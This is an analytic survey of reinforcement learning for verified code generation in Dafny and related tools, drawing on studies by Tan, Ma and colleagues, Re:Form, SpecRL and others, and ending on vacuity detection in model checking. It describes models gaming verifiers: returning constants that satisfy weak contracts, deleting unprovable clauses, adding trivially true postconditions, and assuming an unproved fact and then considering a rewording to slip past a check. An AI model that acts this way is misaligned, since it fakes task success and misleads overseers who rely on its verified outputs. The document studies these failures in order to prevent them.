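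Reviewers can be too generous about weak postconditions. One CLEVER problem asks for a string with the case of its letters flipped, but the reference contract requires only that each output letter have the opposite case from the input letter, so it would permit "QQQQQ" for "hello". Sosso and colleagues call the contract an uncommon but defensible reading. *Spec-Harness* treats nearly the same looseness in `changeCase` as a defect, which seems the better judgment, since it is hard to imagine a user accepting "QQQQQ".

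Contracts that only forbid harm are harder to classify. Suppose the contract for a bank transfer requires that no balance become negative and that the total amount of money stay the same. A program that does nothing meets this contract. Proving the contract is still valuable because it rules out overdrafts and transfers that create or destroy money. Similarly, a proof that a program never reads outside its memory excludes a serious class of errors but does not show that the program does anything useful.

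Whether such a contract is adequate depends on what else the user knows about the code. If the bank already has a transfer program that passes its tests, the do-nothing program is ruled out, and the proof adds a guarantee that the tests could not give. But if a model writes the program from the contract alone, it can validly submit the do-nothing program, and if training rewards acceptance by the verifier, that program gets the same reward as a working transfer. The bank would reject it, so the contract is too weak to be the full specification of a transfer and needs another postcondition specifying which accounts change and by how much.

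## How training against a verifier rewards trivial programs

A program like the do-nothing bank transfer is a problem in training only if a model actually writes it and training then makes it more common. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts the program.
2. Some training tasks have contracts that a *degenerate implementation* satisfies, meaning a program that meets the contract without doing the intended task.
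3. On those tasks, the model initially writes degenerate programs more often than real solutions.
4. Training makes rewarded programs more likely.

If all four hold, the model will write more and more degenerate programs on these tasks, and its average reward will rise.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), which describes a way to train models on verified code, defines a correct output for a specification as any program that the verifier accepts. This definition works as long as the specification captures the whole problem. If the specification leaves something out, grading the reward more finely doesn't help. Ma and colleagues score a program from 0 to 1 by the weighted fraction of proof obligations it discharges, and add a bonus of 2 if everything verifies. When a contract demands only `result >= 0`, the body `result := 0` discharges every obligation and earns 3, the highest possible score.

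The weak contracts in the previous section support the second premise, and synthetic datasets contain weak contracts too. *ExVerus* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing Verus proofs, drew on a synthetic dataset in which many tasks had tautological preconditions and postconditions. To filter these out, a language model judged each task five times under slightly different prompts, and 67 tasks passed the majority vote.

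The third premise is the least certain. Degenerate programs have an advantage because they are short. A model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and any token can spoil the result. If each token independently had a 98% chance of being acceptable, a 10-token program would be correct 82% of the time and a 200-token program 1.8% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The difficulty of the proof probably matters more than length. `result := 0` has no loop and needs no invariant, whereas a real solution often needs several, and models can be very bad at finding them. When Ma and colleagues gave an untrained 35-billion-parameter model correct code from SWE-Proof and asked it to add only the missing proof annotations, it succeeded on 3.1% of the held-out tasks.

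However, prompts usually also describe the task in words, and a model trained on a lot of ordinary code will tend to attempt the described task. A program that returns a constant may therefore be a rare first guess, even though it is easy to write.

### Groups of eight samples

How strongly training amplifies a degenerate program depends on the algorithm. Tan used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The model writes K programs, and program i, with reward rᵢ, receives the *advantage*

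Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the K rewards. Training raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

Suppose each group has K = 8 attempts at a weakly specified task, and each attempt has a 1% chance of being a real solution and a 10% chance of being degenerate. A group contains at least one real solution with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, and at least one degenerate program with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the verifier accepts exactly one of the eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The accepted program gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each rejected program gets about −0.38.

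These advantages don't depend on whether the accepted program is real or degenerate, so if a group contains both, both get the same positive advantage. Training therefore reinforces both, but it reinforces the degenerate one ten times as often, which is enough to crowd out the real one.

A small model shows how. Treat "degenerate", "real" and "rejected" as three options, each with one adjustable score that determines its probability. A standard policy-gradient update changes the score of option a in proportion to

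πₐ (rₐ − r̄)

where πₐ is the option's current probability, rₐ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Both accepted options have the same rₐ − r̄, so the more common one gains faster, which makes it more common still. Following these updates from the starting chances above gives:

| Stage | Degenerate | Real solution | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.11 |
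| Early | 51% | 1.8% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Later | 92% | 1.0% | 7% | 0.93 |
| Late | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.99 |

By the "later" stage, the average reward has risen more than eightfold, but the chance of a real solution is back where it started. If the contract had rejected the degenerate program, the same updates would have kept raising the real solution's share toward 100%. GRPO's division by σ changes the speed of training but, on average, not its path. A language model is more complicated because all tasks share its parameters, so both real solutions and a tendency to return 0 may carry over from other tasks to this one.

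Weak tasks also influence training out of proportion to their number. If all eight programs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With success probability p, a group has mixed outcomes with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are weak, with the chances above, and the rest accept only real solutions, which the model finds 1% of the time. Then 61% of the groups on weak tasks have mixed outcomes, compared with 7.7% of the others, so the weak fifth supplies about two thirds of the groups the model learns from.

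Choosing tasks by pass rate can add to this. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), a system for proving mathematical theorems in Lean, trained on statements with pass rates between 1/8 and 1/2. *Seed-Prover* (2025), also for mathematics, dropped problems that it could already prove more than a quarter of the time. Such filtering makes sense because very easy and very hard tasks produce few mixed groups. For code, though, a window from 1/8 to 1/2 would exclude a hard task that the model solves in 1% of attempts, but admit the same task if a weak contract let the model pass by returning a constant in another 20%. An upper limit at least removes tasks whose loopholes the model already finds on most attempts.

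### Tan's Dafny experiment

The clearest observation of this in training comes from Tan's thesis, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The tasks were APPS programming problems in the Dafny versions from Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding benchmark, with 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a description in words, a contract, sometimes helper functions, and a method with an empty body. The model wrote eight programs per training task, each in a single attempt without feedback from the verifier.

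A program earned 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause, or used `assume false` or the attribute that switches verification off. Tan disabled the usual penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior, which removed one safeguard against any drift toward a single kind of answer.

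The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to a best of 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. The run took about 200,000 verifier calls.

These mean rewards include partial credit, so they can be higher than the pass rates. For a mean reward R, the pass rate lies between (R − 0.1)/0.9, if every failed program compiled, and R, if none did. A mean reward of 0.581 therefore means that Dafny accepted between 53% and 58% of the programs. Before training, it accepted at most 2.2% of the model's programs, counting both degenerate and real ones, so the 10% starting chance in the example above is higher than this model's average. At 2%, a group of eight would still contain at least one degenerate program 15% of the time.

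Tan then read the programs that the model had written for five validation tasks, logged at each checkpoint. The accepted ones were often short, and the answers to each task changed less and less between checkpoints. One of the five, called Cowbell Packing, supplied two integers and a sequence of integers, and its only postcondition was that the result be nonnegative. The model filled in a single line:

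```
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

This program ignores all three inputs, meets the contract, and earned the full reward.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. The prompt included a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes it as ab − a − b + 1, and the contract required the result to be nonnegative and equal to that function's value. The model simply called the function:

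```
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

Tan calls both cases *specification hacking*, which means earning the verifier's reward by exploiting a specification without changing it. The Cowbell program is the worse of the two because it is wrong. The farm program takes the shortcut described in the previous section and calls the helper function that defines the answer. This spoils the task for training or testing, but the program returns the right number if the helper does.

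The check for altered contracts could not catch either program because neither alters its contract. The thesis also defines a "hack rate", the fraction of accepted programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden construct. `result := 0` does neither, so it is counted as a success and not as a hack.

The partial credit encouraged a third pattern, in which the model settled on templates that compile but prove nothing. GRPO makes this incentive stronger than you would expect from a reward of 0.1. If one program in a group of eight compiles without verifying and the other seven earn 0, dividing by σ cancels the size of the reward, so the compiling program gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone verified program would get.

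Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar drift toward short programs in training that used no program verifier. They trained two models of about a billion parameters or less to write Python. When the reward came only from a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code, the models tended to write shorter programs with fewer warnings but not reliably more correct ones. A shorter program has less code for a linter to flag, much as `result := 0` leaves a verifier less to prove. Combining the linter with unit tests reduced the problem.

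The share of the 0.581 that came from specification hacking is unknown. The inspection covered five tasks, less than 2% of the validation set, and Tan describes it as diagnostic, not exhaustive. It shows that the model earned full reward in both of these ways, and the short, repetitive answers suggest that it did so often. Running every accepted program on the test cases that come with APPS could in principle show how many are wrong, although the farm program would pass.

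### Filtering the tasks

Tan addressed this by removing the bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every Dafny task in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on how difficult it was, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and allowed a little leakage. This left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, with 919 for training and 230 for testing.

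The filtering kept 196 of the benchmark's 677 APPS tasks, or 29%, and 58% of the tasks from other sources. That fits the suspicion that the first run's data was unusually easy to exploit, though the thesis doesn't explain why that run had 883 APPS tasks when the benchmark lists 677. The difficulty threshold also removed easy tasks with sound contracts, so not all of the 1,185 rejected tasks were defective.

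The thesis reports no comparison of the model's scores with human judgment. Comparing a contract with a description is similar to a problem studied in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes a judge that decides whether a coding task's tests match its instructions. The judge could explore the code and run commands, and its best version was also given the correct solution. Against human labels, that version reached 76% precision and 87% recall. It reached 100% precision and 83% recall when judging whether the instructions were clear. Given the errors in matching tests to instructions, Tan's filter probably left some weak contracts in.

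On the filtered tasks, the mean held-out reward started at 0.003, reached 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. Tan interprets the lower rewards to mean that the reward signal became more faithful but sparser, with fewer groups of mixed outcomes to learn from. That is plausible, but the drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much hacking the filter removed. The new tasks came from eight sources instead of one, excluded the easiest problems and required the model to return its code in a structured format, so a model that didn't hack would also have scored lower.

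Memorization of the training tasks can't alone explain the fall at the end of the run, because the training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090. Both final rewards, 0.090 and 0.097, are just below 0.1, the reward for a program that compiles but fails to verify. A model that nearly always wrote code that compiled, but never code that verified, would get these scores. This explanation is a guess, because the thesis doesn't break down the final reward between compiling and verifying, and the pass rate behind 0.097 could be anything from 0 to 9.7%.

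This matters for the result that the thesis's abstract highlights, an improvement in "verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%" on the filtered tasks. The 9.7% is the 7B model's mean reward at the end of training, with one attempt per task. The 31.1% is the share of tasks on which a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced a verified program within four attempts, with the verifier's error messages provided between attempts. Tan acknowledges in the chapter that the model, the number of attempts and the reward all changed together. A fairer baseline is the 30B model's result before training, which was 5.4%.

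That system did improve a great deal, mostly on its first try. Of 90 logged validation runs that ended in a verified program, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In 293 of the 558 training runs where the first attempt failed, the later answers shrank to nothing or almost nothing, such as an empty method body. The thesis discusses only one of the accepted programs in detail and doesn't count the degenerate ones, so it is unclear whether filtering ended the hacking or only made it rarer.

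### Does the model look for loopholes?

A model that sometimes returned 0, for whatever reason, would be rewarded for it on some tasks and would then return 0 more often. Tan writes that models "exploit" weak specifications, which suggests that they notice a gap and decide to use it, but the four premises don't require this.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows that the effect appears even when nothing in the system could understand a loophole. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers, such as one that accepts an arithmetic answer if the first number in the text is correct. A simple search then sampled answer templates, kept those with high rewards and mutated them. On the arithmetic problems, the search reached a mean reward of 0.967, but a stricter checker accepted only 15.4% of the answers. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, reward and correctness were both 0.762.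 A policy-gradient learner with one score per template, much like the three-option model above, also kept a high reward with low correctness.

Ray did not train a language model. In a separate test on the arithmetic task, random queries found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. But Ray had also written the pool of answers, which largely determines how easy exploits are to find.

Results from before training also point toward sampling. Ma and colleagues told their models to leave the contract alone. Before any reward could have taught them otherwise, the models still changed it in 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on their size. Once such changes were penalized, the largest model's rate fell close to zero on DafnyBench.

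Tan's validation tasks were not in the training set, so whatever the model learned carried over to new problems. It may have learned a general preference for short answers that sometimes pass. Or it may have learned to check whether the contract permits a constant and return one if it does, which is closer to what people mean by looking for a loophole. An experiment could distinguish these by keeping the description of Cowbell Packing, replacing `result >= 0` with a full postcondition, and checking whether the model still returns 0. Returning 0 would indicate a general preference, while a serious attempt at the problem would indicate that the model's choice depends on the gap in the contract.

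Agents that can use tools and react to feedback sometimes do literally search. Ma and colleagues report an episode in which a model was given a contract that no program could meet. The model worked out that no suitable value existed and assumed the missing fact instead of proving it. The verifier accepted this, but a separate check penalized it, and in its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check. This is a single episode, and the model cheated on the proof instead of exploiting a weak contract, but random sampling does not describe its behavior well.

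Filtering out contracts with obvious trivial solutions removes most of the problem if models find degenerate programs only by chance. But if models search for such programs, stronger models will find gaps that the filter's author, or the model that scored the tasks, overlooked.

### Larger models and other rewards

None of the other studies repeats Tan's experiment on a larger model and counts the degenerate programs. The closest evidence from a major developer is *The Verification Horizon*, where the reward came from software tests rather than formal contracts. The report distinguishes wrong solutions that pass because the tests are incomplete from what it calls reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits leaked information, for instance by finding the original fix online. The specification hacking Tan observed fits mostly in the first category, since the model needed nothing beyond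 the prompt.

The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo to fix real software bugs. In one set of training attempts, 60% passed the tests. Among the 4.3% in which the agent retrieved material containing the solution, 72% passed. Attempts that edited the tests or the scripts that run them had lower pass rates, after the team had closed several known leaks. Training can be expected to reinforce shortcuts that are still rewarded. In a run without further controls, the pass rate could rise while the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut eventually fell sharply.

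The team then added a monitor that checks each attempt and penalizes suspicious access to information, and kept updating it as new shortcuts appeared. Averaged over three benchmarks, attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and attempts that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same kind of monitor for training and for measuring these results, so a shortcut it missed would count as a clean success. The results are still good evidence for the fourth premise in a production setting, but they don't show how often formal contracts allow trivial programs or how often large models write them.

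The largest verifier-trained runs also leave that question open. After training, Ma and colleagues' 35B model produced verified programs for 93.5% of the held-out DafnyBench tasks and 100% of those in SWE-Proof. The researchers checked that the model had kept the given contracts, but not whether those contracts were strong enough to exclude trivial programs. In a further experiment, the model also had to fix the actual Python project. It fully verified its program in 88.1% of cases and passed the project's hidden tests in 72.5%. The proof covered a separate program that models the required behavior, while the tests ran on the repaired project, so a correct and fully specified proof could accompany a faulty repair. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how often the model hacked the specification.

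## Models that write or weaken the specification themselves

Tan's model could exploit only contracts that were already weak, because it got no reward for changing a contract. A model that writes the contract itself can produce a weak one for any task. The problem is then no longer limited to the training tasks described in the second of the four premises, those with contracts that a degenerate implementation satisfies.

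How to respond depends on the model's task. In *specification synthesis*, the model receives finished code and writes a contract for it, together with the invariants the proof needs, so there may be no existing contract to compare the new one with. In code generation against a fixed contract, the model must return the contract unchanged, and a program can detect any edit by comparing the two versions. An agent that writes both the contract and the code, as in Philipp's SPARK project, has the most freedom, since it can adjust either one until they agree.

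### Why a weaker contract pays

Suppose a model receives the correct body of `Max` and has to write its contract. The postcondition `ensures true` verifies at once. The full postcondition also verifies, but only if the model finds the right invariants. If it drops the clause `r in s`, it no longer needs the invariant `r in s` either. In a non-recursive method, each postcondition clause adds something to prove and never helps prove the rest. So if a model is rewarded when the verifier accepts its output, deleting a clause never lowers its reward and often raises it.

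A contract that is too weak can make a caller's proof fail, because Dafny verifies the caller using only what the contract guarantees about the called method. A method with no callers doesn't get this check.

### Comparing the contract with a reference

*Re:Form* observed this in training. Its data came from about 20,000 Dafny programs, most of them translated from Python, with contracts and invariants written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning on another 4,500. At first they rewarded a model if its output compiled and if Dafny verified it.

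The models learned to leave out clauses they couldn't prove and to add trivially true ones. One constructor for a board of nine cells had a long list of postconditions such as `-1.111 == -1.111` and `11 > 10`, none of which mentioned the cells.

The researchers then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as Claude's. If the reference contract has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the model's has P′ and Q′, Dafny must prove

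P ⇒ P′

P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q)

The first formula requires the model's contract to cover every input that the reference covers, and the second requires it to guarantee at least as much on those inputs. Any program that meets a contract passing both checks also meets the reference, by Hoare's rule for stricter preconditions and looser postconditions.

For the maximum, the precondition `|s| == 1` fails the first check because the reference allows longer sequences. The postcondition "r is at least every element" fails the second because it doesn't imply that r occurs in s. The verification reward is still necessary because `ensures false` implies every Q and so passes the second check. The verifier rejects it because no terminating code can meet it.

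The table gives results on 512 held-out programs. "Strong" is the percentage of contracts that passed the comparison with the reference.

| Model size | Fine-tuned only: verified / strong | Verification reward: verified / strong | Comparison reward added: verified / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
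| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

Training with only the verification reward raised the smallest model's verified share by 59 percentage points but its strong share by less than 3. The 14B model showed the same pattern, so size didn't remove the incentive to write weak contracts. Adding the comparison reward lowered the verified share at every size and raised the strong share by 9 to 19 points. A nontrivial contract can also fail the comparison, for instance if it is stronger than the reference in one respect and weaker in another, or if Dafny can't find the proof.

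On 300 harder programs, each combining several functions, the gains were smaller in percentage points. The 14B model's verified share rose from 8.3% after fine-tuning to 14.0%, and its strong share rose from 4.7% to 7.7%. For this test, the researchers also added two terms to the training objective to keep the model's outputs varied and close to those of the fine-tuned model.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge a specification's strength by eye. A method searches a grid for a princess, marked "p". The model trained only on verification guaranteed only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the grid's size. The model with the comparison reward wrote that if both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no princess, and that if neither is −1, the position holds one. The paper calls this contract strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it doesn't cover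 the case where exactly one coordinate is −1, so it permits the answer (−1, 3), which the reference excludes.

### Counting the wrong outputs it rejects

The comparison reward is all or nothing, and it can be no more demanding than the reference. If the reference postcondition is `true`, so is the standard the model has to meet. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the comparison with *negative tests*, which pair an input with a wrong output. They ran each method on concrete inputs and had a language model propose wrong outputs that a weak contract might let through. A candidate contract earns

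0.05 (readable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of negative tests rejected)

Each part counts only if the candidate has passed the earlier ones. An overly strict precondition also lowers the reward, because a contract rejects nothing on inputs that its precondition excludes.

The method `findItem`, which reports whether a list contains an item with a given name, shows the difference. The reference contract requires only that such an item exists if the method returns true, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. This contract rejects 2 of the 8 negative tests. A model trained with a reward like *Re:Form*'s added the requirement that the method return true if the first item matches. The resulting contract earned full reward because it is stronger than the reference, but it rejects only 5 of the 8 tests, and a program that checks only the first item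 would satisfy it. The model trained on negative tests required the method to return true exactly when any item matches, and its contract rejects all 8.

Huang and colleagues also give a score of zero to candidates with vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without this rule, `ensures true` would score 0.50 for verifying, even if it rejected no tests. A serious contract that compiles but doesn't verify, perhaps because one invariant is missing, scores 0.20. In a group of one vacuous contract and seven serious contracts that score 0.20, GRPO would give the vacuous one an advantage of +2.65 without the rule and −2.65 with it.

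The rule removes only the most obvious case. A clause such as `r >= 0` may not count as vacuous, and if it verifies, it still receives at least 0.50, which is more than any serious attempt receives when its proof fails. The reward for rejecting tests helps only once the model can write a stronger contract that also verifies.

The main test used 232 long programs, averaging 227 lines and nearly six methods each. For the 7B model, training on negative tests raised the average share of negative tests rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%, while training with the reward modeled on *Re:Form*'s resulted in 17.6%. The share of contracts that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute that gain to more informative contracts on called methods, which make it possible to prove the methods that call them. The improvement on negative tests might partly reflect the model's familiarity with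 that kind of test from training. However, the share of contracts at least as strong as the reference, a measure not used in training, also doubled, from 2.9% to 5.9%.

The researchers then removed parts of the reward, using the 1.5B model:

| Training | Verified | Negative tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| No reward for rejecting tests | Below 4.42% | 19.11% |
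| No reward for verifying | Below 1.72% | 29.42% |

Removing the test reward lowered the share of tests rejected by 14.1% in relative terms. Removing the verification reward raised it by 32.3%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning. Negative tests penalize only contracts that allow too much, and `ensures false` would reject every negative test. The verifier penalizes contracts that guarantee more than the code does, so both rewards are needed. No run removed the zero score for vacuous clauses, so the ablation doesn't show how much that rule contributes.

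### When the code itself is wrong

These rewards assume that the code is correct. If a faulty `Max` returned the first element, it would return 3 for [3, 7], and the correct answer, 7, could become a negative test. The contract the user wanted would then fail verification, while one that described the bug would earn full reward. Huang and colleagues say that they measure how well a contract describes the code, not whether the code does what someone intended.

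In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, along with the problem descriptions. They asked the models to write a contract for each program that would check the code against the description, but didn't tell them that the code was wrong. A faithful contract should make verification fail.

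Some of the faulty programs passed. The researchers called a contract *weak* if it was too loose to expose the bug and *misled* if it followed the code's wrong behavior.

| Model | Contracts with valid syntax | Faulty code passed | Misled | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (17%) | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (5%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13%) | 36 | 33 |

The split between misled and weak is less certain than the totals. A tool assigned these labels by running each program on contest tests and checking its contract during the run. But a program that provably meets its contract should break it at run time only when the input violates the precondition. Some contracts labeled "misled" may therefore just have preconditions that are too strict, and a contract that copied the bug exactly could be labeled "weak". People who classified 150 of the models' contracts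 by hand also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27).

The researchers only prompted the models, so there was no verifier reward. But their results suggest that such a reward would favor contracts written from the code alone. Across 500 correct programs and three models, 22.7% of contracts verified when the models saw only the code, and 18.5% when they also saw the description.

In one problem, the program must compute the number of cells in a rhombus that grows by adding all neighboring cells. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the code's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the description, it defined the count recursively, as the description does, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matches this definition. The second contract is a better check on the code because it doesn't assume the formula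 is correct, but a reward for successful verification would favor the first.

Failed verification is poor evidence of a bug in this setting, since more than 80% of contracts for correct programs failed too. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a contract that the researchers classified as correct. Faulty code passed more often when the program was easier to verify. With GPT-5.4-mini, it passed under 43% of valid contracts for programs without branches or loops, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. For programs with nested loops, where almost nothing verified, the GPT-5.4-mini rate was below 4%. Better provers could therefore let more faulty code through unless the contracts also improve.

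Letting the models revise their contracts helped somewhat. In one workflow, a model wrote the contract from the description alone, then revised it using the verifier's messages until a judge model accepted it. This raised the share of faulty programs with a correct contract from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5's results peaked after the first revision and then declined. Wang and colleagues suspect that later revisions can make a contract fit the faulty code more closely. They tested small contest programs and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current agents with full reasoning might do better.

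### A contract the model must return unchanged

A model has no legitimate reason to edit a contract that someone else supplies. Ma and colleagues built their reward around this principle. Their integrity audit extracts the contract from each submission and compares it with the original clause by clause, ignoring layout and the order of independent clauses. A second check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a statement without proof.

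The reward begins with the proof obligations, sorted into five categories. If category c has N_c obligations and the submission fails e_c of them, its share discharged is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

The *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that the task contains. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1. Preconditions of called methods and safety checks such as array bounds have weight 0.5, and invariants and termination have 0.25. With equal weights, a program that proved only easy obligations could score about as well as one that had made real progress on the postcondition. The score is then

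s = Ω − 1 (if the contract changed) − 3 (if the proof check failed) + 2 (if the program verifies and passes the audit)

For the maximum, suppose the only obligations counted are the two postcondition clauses. Five possible outcomes are:

| What the model does | Ω | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proves both clauses | 1 | 3 |
| Proves "at least every element" but not "r occurs in s" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletes "r occurs in s" and verifies the rest | 1 | 0 |
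| Never submits anything | – | −1.5 |
| Assumes the result instead of proving it | 1 | −2 |

The second and third programs may have identical bodies. The honest one keeps the unproved clause and scores 0.5, while the other deletes it, passes verification and scores 0. Since programs with altered contracts score at most 0 and honest attempts score at least 0, GRPO will favor the honest partial proof within a group of attempts at the same task, even though the verifier rejects it.

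Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the episode starts. They remove the bodies from the given program, run the verifier on what remains and record how many obligations of each kind are open. If they counted the obligations in each submission instead, a model could raise the share it discharges by adding easy ones. A submission with two unproved postconditions and eight copies of `invariant true` would discharge 8 of 10 obligations. With the fixed count, it discharges 0 of 2.

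When the 35-billion-parameter model had to write both code and proof for held-out tasks, training raised its verified rate on DafnyBench from 66.1% to 93.5%. On SWE-Proof the rate started at 56.3% and reached 100%. When the reward was 1 for sound verification and 0 otherwise, with the other settings unchanged, the model reached only 71.0% on DafnyBench. Partial credit helps most when every attempt in a group fails.

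Part of the result came from a second model, trained separately to write proof annotations, which could finish a proof when the first model's code was right. Without the second model, the rates were 88.7% and 87.5%. The researchers also chose the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

The audit largely achieved its purpose. By the end of training, audit failures were close to zero on DafnyBench, and 0.4% of code-generation submissions on SWE-Proof failed. The contract comparison is more reliable than the proof check because it has a known right answer. The proof check relies on a list of forbidden constructs and will miss any that the list omits.

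### What the audit cannot repair

An integrity audit prevents the model from changing the specification, but it doesn't detect a specification that was too easy to satisfy from the start. For example, returning 0 in Tan's Cowbell Packing task would pass both of Ma and colleagues' checks.

Human-written specifications can also be too weak. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, each of which let an incorrect implementation verify. The high pass rate on SWE-Proof doesn't show how demanding its contracts are. In 243 of its 500 tasks, the reference program verifies without any proof annotations, which could mean that the code is simple or that the contract requires little.

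An exact comparison can discourage a model from fixing a weak contract. Suppose the contract for the maximum lacks "r occurs in s", and the model adds the clause and proves that its code meets the stronger contract. The audit treats the addition as a change, so the model scores at most 0. If it had left the contract unchanged and returned an upper bound, it would have scored 3. The stronger contract would satisfy *Re:Form*'s two implications, which require only that the new contract be at least as strong as the old one. But the verifier would have to prove them for each altered contract, while an exact comparison needs no proof. Accepting stronger contracts without rewarding them would also give the model no reason to do the extra work.

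*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building verified software from a specification that is reviewed and then frozen. During the review, a person checks that the specification matches what was intended, and reviewing agents search for counterexamples, which become tests that the specification must reject. After the freeze, the environment blocks the implementing agents' attempts to edit the specification file through their editing tools and common shell commands. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can instead report the conflict with evidence.

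That lets an agent honestly report that a contract is impossible, an option the model in Ma and colleagues' episode lacked when it assumed the missing fact. Agents are less likely to report a weak contract, because it makes their work easier instead of blocking it, and they may finish without noticing that something is missing.

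## Vacuity detection in model checking

Hardware engineers met the same problem in the 1990s with model checkers, which take a finite model of a system and a formula in temporal logic and decide whether the model satisfies the formula. When the formula fails, the tool usually prints a counterexample, a trace that an engineer can study. When it holds, the tool reports success, and nobody has a reason to look further even if a mistake has made the formula trivial. Researchers therefore added another automatic check, which runs after a formula has passed and tests whether each part of it affected the result.

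### Requests that never come

The model consists of a finite set of states, one of them initial, with arrows to the possible next states and a list of the basic facts that are true in each. Every state has at least one successor, so every execution goes on forever. The formulas here need three operators:

- AX p: p holds in every next state.
- AG p: p holds in the current state and in every state reachable from it.
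- AF p: every path eventually reaches a state where p holds.

Writing E instead of A changes "every path" to "some path", so EF p means that some path reaches a state where p holds.

The requirement "every request is followed by an acknowledgement" becomes AG(req ⇒ AF ack). In *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, Beatty and Bryant (1994) used the term antecedent failure for cases where such a formula holds only because no request ever occurs. Like the precondition that required a version 3 message, the formula may be exactly what the engineer meant. Often the system's environment controls the requests. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) point out that if such an environment never makes a request, it satisfies the formula by itself, and any design connected to it would pass.

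In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) and a longer 2001 version, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. Among the formulas that passed non-vacuously, examining an example trace revealed a problem in about 10%.

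These figures come from one team's experience with its own designs, not from a controlled study. They are also from first runs, when mistakes are most common. But they persuaded other researchers that vacuity was worth detecting automatically.

### Testing whether a subformula matters

Antecedent failure covers only formulas with an implication. Beer and colleagues generalized it to any part of a formula. Let φ be a formula, ψ a part of it that occurs once, and K a model. Let φ[ψ ← x] be φ with ψ replaced by x.

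- ψ *affects* φ in K if, for some formula x, φ and φ[ψ ← x] have different truth values in K.
- φ is *vacuous* in K if some subformula of φ does not affect it.

In a system without requests, `AF ack` doesn't affect AG(req ⇒ AF ack), because the formula stays true whatever stands in its place.

Taken literally, the definition requires infinitely many replacements, but one is enough because of a property called *polarity*. ψ is positive in φ if an even number of negations apply to it, and negative if the number is odd. The left side of an implication counts as negated, since a ⇒ b means ¬a ∨ b. In AG(req ⇒ AX ack), `ack` is positive and `req` is negative.

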